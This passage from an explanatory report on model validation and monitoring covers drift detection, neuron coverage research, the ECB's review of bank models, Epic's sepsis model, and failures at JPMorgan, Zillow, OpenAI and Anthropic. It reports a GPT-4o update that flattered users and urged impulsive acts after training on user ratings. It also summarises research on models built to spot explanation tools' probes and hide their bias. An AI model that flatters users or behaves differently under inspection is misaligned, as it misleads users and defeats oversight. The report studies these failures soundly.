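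Uddin also proposes retraining the LSTM if its monthly AUC stays below 0.85 for two months. But the LSTM scored 0.8579 on the later data, so the fall that prompted the rule would not have triggered it. A threshold based on the difference between the LSTM's AUC and either its approved score or the score of a simpler model running alongside it would have been more useful.

### Neuron coverage, a borrowed test that failed

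Software engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Tests can't find a fault in a line they never run. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the code is short and nearly all of it runs on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten test inputs ran 100% of the code but never activated more than 34% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The paper introduced the best-known substitute, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level on at least one test.

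Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage in software testing, but a neuron, unlike a line of code, isn't an instruction that can be right or wrong by itself. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. They counted a fault whenever a slightly altered image, known as an adversarial example, made the network give a wrong answer. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

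Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks didn't improve as coverage rose. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) found, across four datasets and five networks, that the variety of the test images was a better guide than coverage to how many faults a test set would reveal. Measuring variety doesn't require access to the network's internals, so a validator could use it on a vendor's model.

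NLC, a more sophisticated version of coverage, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding tests can lower this kind of score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the first two. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

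Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models, including versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the test set, in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure and 30 on another. So coverage can show that a test set is narrow, but it gives almost no indication of whether the tests would find a fault.

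Kim and colleagues argue that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, and that researchers have been wrong to judge one by the other. Their argument is fair, and in ordinary software, too, high code coverage doesn't guarantee that tests find bugs. But a validator who wants to know whether testing would have exposed a harmful fault needs a measure of the tests' ability to reveal faults.

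In mutation testing, another technique borrowed from software, engineers plant faults on purpose and count how many the tests catch. Kim and colleagues did this with 101 faulty versions of an image model. The original test images caught 44 of them, and slightly altered images that didn't change the healthy model's answers caught 46. The difference is too small to matter, and both sets of images missed more than half of the faults.

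### Explanations and automated graders

A validator who relies on one explanation tool needs to know whether another would give the same answer. In Uddin's fraud experiment, SHAP ranked the customer's device among the most important inputs, but the AUC rose by 0.001 when Uddin removed the device and identity inputs and retrained the model. Both results can be correct, because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information. SHAP describes how much the model uses an input, which is what a reviewer looking for unfair treatment needs to know. To decide whether a bank should collect device data, a reviewer needs to know how well the model performs when retrained without those data.

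Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German loan records. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, so at least some of the explanations were incomplete, but we can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone.

Other researchers built models whose decision rules they knew. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues made deliberately biased models that could detect the artificial records these tools use to probe a model. The models discriminated on real people's records but not on the artificial ones, so the tools often attributed their decisions to a harmless input. A modelling team is unlikely to build such a model by accident, so the result matters more for purchased models, where the vendor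 may have something to hide and the bank can't inspect the code.

Validators increasingly use one language model to grade another. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), asked people and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. But it sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and it tended to favour longer answers. Current models are much stronger, so these figures no longer show how well a model can grade.

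A grader can also agree with human reviewers most of the time and still be useless. Suppose 5% of a bank's automated letters contain a serious error. A grader that approves every letter will agree with a perfect human reviewer 95% of the time but catch none of the errors. The bank should instead measure how many bad letters the grader catches and how many good ones it rejects. Planting known errors in a sample of letters, as in mutation testing, is an easy way to do this.

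### From benchmark data to a bank or insurer

Input checks should carry over to banks and insurers fairly well, because a broken column looks much the same in any table. Based on Singh's results, though, a lender using the PSI should have at least about 250 cases in each batch, so one with 100 applicants a month would have to compare whole quarters. A lender would also do better to compare December with the previous December than with July, since none of these experiments included the seasonal patterns of real borrowing.

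Drift detectors that rely on a model's errors are useful in practice only where outcomes arrive quickly. Cerqueira and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came within 500 to 2,500 cases of the end of a change, depending on the dataset. A card issuer can process that many payments in minutes, so its delay is mostly the time customers take to report fraud. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month takes two and a half months to make 2,500, and must then wait a year for the outcome of each one. An alarm that was timely by the benchmark's standard could therefore reach this bank more than fourteen months after the change.

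The exact rates are unlikely to transfer. SEED's precision of 23% comes from streams with one artificial change each, and the same detector would give a larger share of false alarms at a bank whose market changes less often. Testing a model on later data depends much less on the benchmark, because the bank uses its own records and needs only their dates. Neuron coverage fails even on the image networks it was designed for, and it can't be calculated for XGBoost, which has no neurons.

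A bank can get more relevant numbers by running the same kind of experiment itself. It could copy last year's applications and change the copy, for example by multiplying a tenth of the incomes by twelve, removing the students, or doubling the recorded defaults from June onwards. It would then run its usual checks and record which changes they detected, how long detection took, and how many alarms they raised on the original data. The bank already has the data and software, and it would learn which faults its monitoring misses before a real one occurs.

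## Studies and surveys of models in use

A bank can plant faults in its own data to measure what its checks would catch, but finding out what they catch in practice requires examining models that firms already rely on. Outsiders rarely get access to these models. Supervisors had it for the euro area's largest banks, and researchers at a university hospital had it for one widely sold medical model. For most other models, the evidence is what firms and engineers have said when asked.

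### European supervisors recheck the banks' models

Large banks in the euro area can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, if supervisors approve. The models estimate the probability of default and the loss given default (the share of a defaulted loan that the bank never recovers). These estimates are used to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier loans more weight. The bank must hold capital equal to a set percentage of that total, so a model that underestimates risk lets it hold less.

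In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began checking whether the internal models banks use to calculate capital were reliable. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them severe. The visits ran from 2017 to 2019, according to an ECB newsletter. Few banks used machine learning to calculate capital at the time, so the review tested model-risk management on the kind of model it was designed for.

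The review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The ECB (2021) explained that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". The average bank's capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points. If a bank had €15 billion of capital and its risk-weighted assets rose from €100 billion to €105 billion, its ratio would fall by about this much.

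The banks' own validators should already have checked these models. Yet for loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that covered loss given default produced at least one severe finding about it, compared with 67% for the probability of default. Many of the problems were in how banks calculated their past losses. In 71% of cases, banks ignored what they lose when they restructure a loan and the borrower pays later, a common fault that suggests why the validators missed so much.

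Suppose a borrower owes €10,000 and the bank agrees to wait two years for it without interest. At a discount rate of 5%, that payment is worth about €9,070 today, so the bank has lost about €930. A bank that ignores the delay records no loss. Back-testing can't find this fault, because the forecasts and the recorded outcomes both leave out the €930. A reviewer would have to examine how the bank measures a loss, which is a matter of conceptual soundness.

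The ECB reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models and sent every bank a letter about practices that fell short of its expectations. It also issued binding decisions to 21 of the banks, listing 45 breaches of existing rules. The largest group of breaches, 14, concerned internal validation. Banks often lacked suitable analyses or thresholds for back-testing, checking how well a model ranked borrowers, or studying overrides. Some had no formal process for classifying model changes, so two similar changes at the same bank might have received different levels of review.

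The ECB could make a bank act once it had found a fault. Of 253 decisions it had issued or was preparing, 74% restricted or modified the use of a model, for example by requiring more cautious values. These restrictions took effect at once, while the banks worked on permanent repairs. A quarter of the required repairs were due in less than a year, more than 40% in 12 to 18 months, and the rest later.

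The 12% increase reflects supervisors' judgment of what the rules required. It is only an indirect measure of the models' errors, because nobody compared the corrected estimates with later losses. Supervisors had more reason to look for too little capital than for too much, which would push the total upwards even if the banks' errors went both ways. Part of the increase came from model changes that the ECB approved during the investigations. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because countries had read the rules differently or because the rules were unclear. It also chose the most important credit models to investigate, so the rates may not apply to minor ones.

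Even allowing for all this, the review is strong evidence that a bank's internal validation can leave large errors in ordinary statistical models. Most of the benefit came from a second reviewer who didn't work for the bank and could restrict a model's use. US supervisors can still examine banks, but the 2026 guidance gives them less to enforce. Machine learning won't make internal validators' work easier, and some of what they missed, such as the unrecorded loss on a delayed payment, would distort an XGBoost model just as badly.

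### A sepsis model that hospitals bought

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. The model was a form of logistic regression, the same family as the bank's original loan formula.

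*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute, IHPI.

At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of those with sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance but not by much. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already treated many of them in good time. The model identified just 183 septic patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, who hadn't received timely antibiotics.

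Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used hospital billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told IHPI that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

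The loan model would have a similar problem if the bank defined default as a borrower's first call from its collections department. The model could score well by learning which borrowers the department already worried about, but it would be little help in deciding whom to call. A validator would probably question that definition regardless of the AUC. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, which could make its predictions depend on decisions doctors had already made.

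The accuracy of the Epic model tested at Michigan varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital couldn't rely on either Epic's figure or Michigan's without testing the model on its own patients.

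Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records, whereas the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table shows the results when they set the alert level at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

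| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. The hospitals kept the old version running silently, much like a shadow release in reverse, so both scored the same patients.

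The alert scores in the table differ too much for one setting to work everywhere. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a routine blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model on them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's cases.

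Some of the improvement could come from the alerts themselves, an example of the performative problem. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, and their sepsis rates didn't change when they switched to the new one.

In August 2025, four years after the first evaluation appeared, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the sepsis model. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well for their patients, while others may never have checked. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that only 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data. The sepsis studies support an ordinary banking rule that the user of a purchased model should compare its predictions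 with local outcomes, but many hospitals had no one whose job was to do this.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

A recall happens when a manufacturer corrects or removes a device that may be faulty or harmful. Recalls therefore give some idea of how often faults get past the checks before launch. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices on the market in the United States with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

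Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. This is one of the few comparisons between products with and without documented validation. But manufacturers decide which products to validate, and those that skip validation may be careless in other ways that lead to recalls. A stock-market listing was an even stronger predictor, with odds 5.9 times as high, though the listing itself is unlikely to make a company's devices less safe.

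Early recalls make up a large share of the total partly because many AI devices are recent. A device that the FDA cleared in 2023, for example, couldn't have had a fifth-year recall by November 2024, when the study ended. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Counting methods may be part of the reason, since Lee and colleagues counted a recall notice once for each device it covered.

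Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller after they adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost completely. Their method pulls weak effects towards zero when data are scarce, so it may understate the benefit of a study, but 43 recalled devices are too few to show how much a study helps, if at all.

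Many of the faults behind recalls of AI-enabled medical devices had little to do with machine learning. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with physical equipment. It attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software problems, such as equipment that was slow to start and scans that got lost or went to several patients. Ordinary software tests and operational monitoring are the right tools for such faults.

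We can also learn very little about drift from recalls. If a model gradually gets worse at reading scans from a new machine, the manufacturer can issue a recall only after someone notices, and even then it might fix the problem with a routine software update instead. A low recall rate could mean that a model works well or that nobody is comparing its output with patients' later diagnoses.

### What banks reported during Covid

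Banks and insurers publish far less than hospitals about how individual models perform in use. One of the better sources on drift in banking is a survey from August 2020, when the pandemic had changed borrowers' circumstances within a few months.

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report on a Bank of England survey in which about 35% of banks, or roughly nine of 26, said that Covid had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because they were too few to represent their sector.

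The survey asked banks to rate the effect on a scale from large negative to large positive. It counted banks rather than models, so a bank with one model out of fifty performing poorly could give the same answer as a bank whose models had all failed. The answers also don't show how the effect changed a bank's finances, as Bholat and colleagues point out.

Some banks that reported no damage in August 2020 may not yet have been able to see it. A model that predicts default within twelve months would not have complete outcomes for loans granted after the first lockdown until spring 2021. Many borrowers were also on payment holidays, which kept missed payments out of the data. A bank would have known sooner about damage to its fraud models or its forecasts of customer enquiries.

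Bholat and colleagues write that traditional models also needed recalibrating, which fits the earlier finding that most limits on monitoring are older than machine learning. The survey shows that a sudden change in the world can damage models at many banks at once. But banks knew about the Covid pandemic without drift alarms, so the survey can't show whether their monitoring would have detected a less obvious change.

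### Surveys of AI use and controls

UK regulators have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The third survey was *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms surveyed, 75% were using AI, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that 86% of firms use AI. Part of the rise from 75% could come from a different mix of firms answering.

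The answers about suppliers are more relevant to validation. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. About 100 firms answered all the questions. According to the same report, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

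Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model also relied on a supplier's assurance. A bank in that position might find that the assurance was correct, but it would have no evidence of its own to show a supervisor. The 81% figure is also more believable than most survey answers about controls, because firms have no reason to exaggerate a weakness to their regulator.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on supervisory work, meetings with firms and trials in which firms test AI under the FCA's observation. According to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the findings included weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA report gives examples of good and poor practice, and firms that volunteer for trials are unlikely to be typical, so it doesn't show how common these weaknesses are.

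The NAIC's surveys of insurers were unusually hard for companies to refuse. For the survey of car insurers, nine US states used their legal power to examine insurers, and 193 companies answered. The results, published in 2022, showed that 88% of these companies used, planned to use or planned to explore AI or machine learning. The equivalent figures for home and life insurers, published in 2023, were 70% and 58%. These percentages are higher than the share with a model in use because they include companies that were only planning to explore AI.

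EIOPA asked European insurers a narrower question and reported in 2024 that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers were already using AI. The American and European figures can't be compared directly, and neither measures whether the models worked. Regulators know much more about how many insurers use AI than about how often monitoring has led an insurer to withdraw or repair a model.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on AI in financial services in May 2025, based mainly on documents and interviews rather than a sample survey. The GAO found that model risk guidance for credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, was more limited in scope and detail than the guidance for banks. It also found that the credit unions' regulator had no power to examine the technology companies that supply them.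 The GAO recommended updating the guidance. It inferred the risk from these gaps in oversight and didn't measure whether credit unions' models performed worse than banks'.

### What engineers say about monitoring

Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers ran machine-learning systems for products that included chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial services. Interviews are better than surveys at explaining why a documented control doesn't work in practice.

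Engineers often complained of false alarms. Those who received too many alerts about small changes in data began to ignore them, as Google's Bigtable team had done with ordinary software. Many engineers dealt with drift by retraining their models often, without first trying to find out what had changed. This is sensible for a team that learns outcomes within hours and can test a new version the same day, but much less sensible for a bank's loan model.

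The engineers had also developed practices that bank validators would recognise. They released new versions in stages and kept older or simpler models ready as a fallback. When a model made an embarrassing mistake in use, some engineers added similar cases to the test data so that later versions had to handle them. A bank could do the same with complaints from rejected applicants, though this can't protect the customers affected by the original mistake.

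Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, but the complaints fit the gaps in testing that Breck and colleagues found at Google. Google has far more engineers than most lenders, so a typical bank is unlikely to do better.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Publicly known failures don't show what share of faulty models validators catch. A firm has no reason to disclose a faulty model that its validators stopped before launch, but one they missed may end up in court or in a newspaper. Suppose banks in one country build 100 faulty models and validators stop 90, while banks in another country build 11 and validators stop one. Outsiders see ten failures in each country, although validators caught 90% of the faulty models in the first and 9% in the second.

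Firms' own records could fill this gap, but their survey answers are a poor substitute. The euro area's banks had validation departments, and most would presumably have said in a survey that they validated their models independently, but inspectors who read the files found severe problems in most investigations. Regulators could learn more by asking how many models the validators rejected last year, how many alarms led to a change, and how long each change took, because firms would find it harder to answer those questions favourably without evidence.

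No published study appears to compare the results of similar firms with and without a model-risk regime. The GAO's account of credit unions suggests one possible comparison, since some are as large as regional banks and make the same kinds of loan. Researchers could compare the gap between predicted and actual defaults at these credit unions and at regional banks. They would have to adjust for differences in borrowers, because credit unions lend only to their members.

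The 2026 US guidance offers another way to test whether validation works, because it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks just above and just below that line should be similar in most other ways, so if the guidance improves models, those of the larger banks should gradually start to predict better. But only a few dozen banks are near $30 billion. Many of those below the line also built validation teams under the 2011 guidance and may keep them. If they do, the two groups would look alike even if validation works well.

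## Case reports of failures that passed the checks

Nobody can calculate how often validation works, but a detailed account of a failure can show the result of each check and who was told. Five failures are unusually well documented: JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss, Zillow's exit from buying homes in 2021, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and two episodes of lower answer quality at Anthropic. Each firm had checks, but some measured the wrong thing, and others gave valid warnings that managers set aside. In other cases, conditions changed, or the fault was in the software around an unchanged model.

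### JPMorgan's halved risk figure

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. In early 2012 its London traders built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The bank limited their risk using value-at-risk (VaR), here the loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. It calculated VaR with a model that did not use machine learning.

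In January 2012, nine months after US regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million. Its traders wanted a new model that would give lower figures, and the bank's Model Review Group approved one on 30 January. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the change immediately cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The bank did not act on a recommendation to lower the limit to $70 million at the same time. By the end of March the traders had tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the CIO was still within its limit. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million; the old one would have given $192 million.

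Part of the reduction came from a formula error. Staff ran the new model through spreadsheets, entering data by hand. The developer had meant one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the one-point change is 40% of the average (2.5%) but only 20% of the sum (5%). The bank's task force on the losses thought this error had probably halved the volatility in the calculation.

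A proper back-test could have exposed an error of that size within a few months. Losses should exceed a correct VaR on about three of the roughly 60 trading days in a quarter. If the stated VaR is half the true one and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about twelve. Catalogue of Catastrophe's *J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, which reproduces the task force's main findings, reports that the reviewers required only limited back-testing and never compared the new model's results with the old one's. They saw no need, reasoning that a more sophisticated model should be more accurate.

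The reviewers noticed the spreadsheets and called the manual process "error prone". They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the CIO to automate the process, but the CIO never did and nobody checked. The man who ran the model each day had also built it, and he reported to the trading side of the office. He told Senate investigators that the bank never gave him enough money for a proper database, and that he didn't find the faults until April or May.

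The comprehensive risk measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress, gave a much better warning. For this portfolio it rose from $1.97 billion in early January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. Technical problems had stopped the calculation for five weeks, so managers first saw the higher figure in March. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", and the head of the trading operation disputed them. The bank's head of model risk replied that the traders' new positions, worth $33 billion, explained the latest increase. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that in early March there was still time to prevent the disastrous trades later that month.

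*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) reports that trading stopped on 23 March, when the head of the CIO learned that the portfolio had broken yet another limit. The public learned of the trades in April. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reported that in May the bank went back to the old model and revised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

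Supervisors also missed the problem. The OCC received copies of the bank's emails about the new model in January and asked no questions. In excerpts published by beSpacific, the Federal Reserve's inspector general said the New York Fed had identified risks in the CIO's trading years earlier but hadn't discussed them with the OCC.

### Zillow's forecasts and Zillow's bids

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold homes. An algorithm estimated each home's value, and analysts also worked on the prices. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing the business. It had written down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

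Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down therefore comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price of roughly $387,000.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and the forecasts clearly failed. Prices had been rising at a record rate, and then their growth slowed. Such a slowdown can cause large losses even when a model is quite accurate for individual homes. If each forecast is off by about 8%, at random in either direction, the errors almost cancel over 9,680 homes, leaving an average error of around 0.1%. But if prices everywhere grow by five points less than expected, Zillow loses 5% on every home. A validator who looked only at the typical error per home would miss that risk.

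The homes Zillow bought were also not a representative sample of the homes it valued. Suppose half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners who know what their house is worth turn down the low offers, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys, even though its average error across all offers is zero. Mind Matters (2021) similarly argues that the algorithms couldn't account for everything homeowners and estate agents know. To detect this problem, a validator would have to wait for the homes Zillow bought to sell, then compare the forecasts with the sale prices.

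The model caused only part of the loss. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that by spring 2021 the company was already worried about the algorithm's accuracy. It was also about to miss its target for buying homes and was falling behind its rival Opendoor, a situation one executive called a "code red". Managers responded with a plan to buy faster. Zillow would offer well above what its algorithm and analysts considered market value, according to the article's description of the plan, quoted in the blog Views by the Bay (2021). CREtech's *Zillow’s Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble* also describes the company adjusting its algorithms to make higher offers.

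Zillow then couldn't repair and resell the homes quickly enough, so it was holding more of them as the market slowed. In *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, Kahn (2021) reports that a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes found huge overpayments in some cities. These could reflect bad forecasts, aggressive bidding or both. No one can tell from the published figures how much of the $304 million came from each cause. But if Zillow had deliberately bid 3% over market value, that alone would account for more than a third of the $31,000 per home.

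The US guidance on model risk is for banks, so the Zillow case provides little evidence about whether bank rules work when firms follow them. Bank-style reviewers would probably have asked how the forecasts performed in past slowdowns and how many unsold homes the company could afford to hold. The answers would not have shown when prices would slow, but a limit on unsold homes would have greatly reduced the losses from the slowdown. Comparing forecasts with sale prices was also least informative when Zillow needed it most, because the company was buying three homes for every one it sold and most of its recent purchases had no sale price yet.

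### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The model generally did well on sets of test questions. The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tried the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged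 the behaviour. It went ahead with the release because users had responded well.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also looked at those ratings, among other results, in A/B tests. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the training rewarded the model for pleasing people and the test counted this as a success. A larger A/B test would have made the measurement more precise but would not have corrected this error. The euro area's banks had a similar problem when both their forecasts and their recorded outcomes left out the cost of delayed repayments.

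The update also combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery under control. The company evaluated the combined version, as the FDA's change plans require for medical devices, but none of its formal tests could detect the problem.

Monitoring after the release worked much better. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI hasn't quantified the harm. In four days, a short time by a bank's standards, someone could quit a job or stop taking a medicine on bad advice.

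The programmer Simon Willison thought "the biggest miss" was that OpenAI trusted the automated tests and A/B results over its human testers (Willison, 2025). That seems right for this release, but it is harder to judge as a general rule because OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. That would give its testers something closer to the standing that bank regulators want validators to have.

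### Faults around a model at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that sometimes made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the system discard the most probable next word. An older workaround had hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

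Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released them to a small canary group first. None of this clearly showed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged system could still score well. Users started complaining in early August, but at first their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic finished fixing its own service in mid-September and gave no estimate of the cost.

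This kind of fault is hard to detect in an average. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Suppose the right servers give a bad answer 10% of the time and the wrong ones 20%. The overall rate then rises from 10% to 10.08%, and detecting that change would take about 870,000 graded answers, by the formula given earlier for loan defaults. If engineers grade the answers from each type of server separately, about 70 from the wrong type are enough. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

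Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live system. In spring 2026 users complained about Claude Code again. This time the causes were three changes to the product itself, which Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | What the checks showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much less waiting |
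| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault, after code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| Word limits on Claude's replies | 16 to 20 April | No decline over several weeks of testing |

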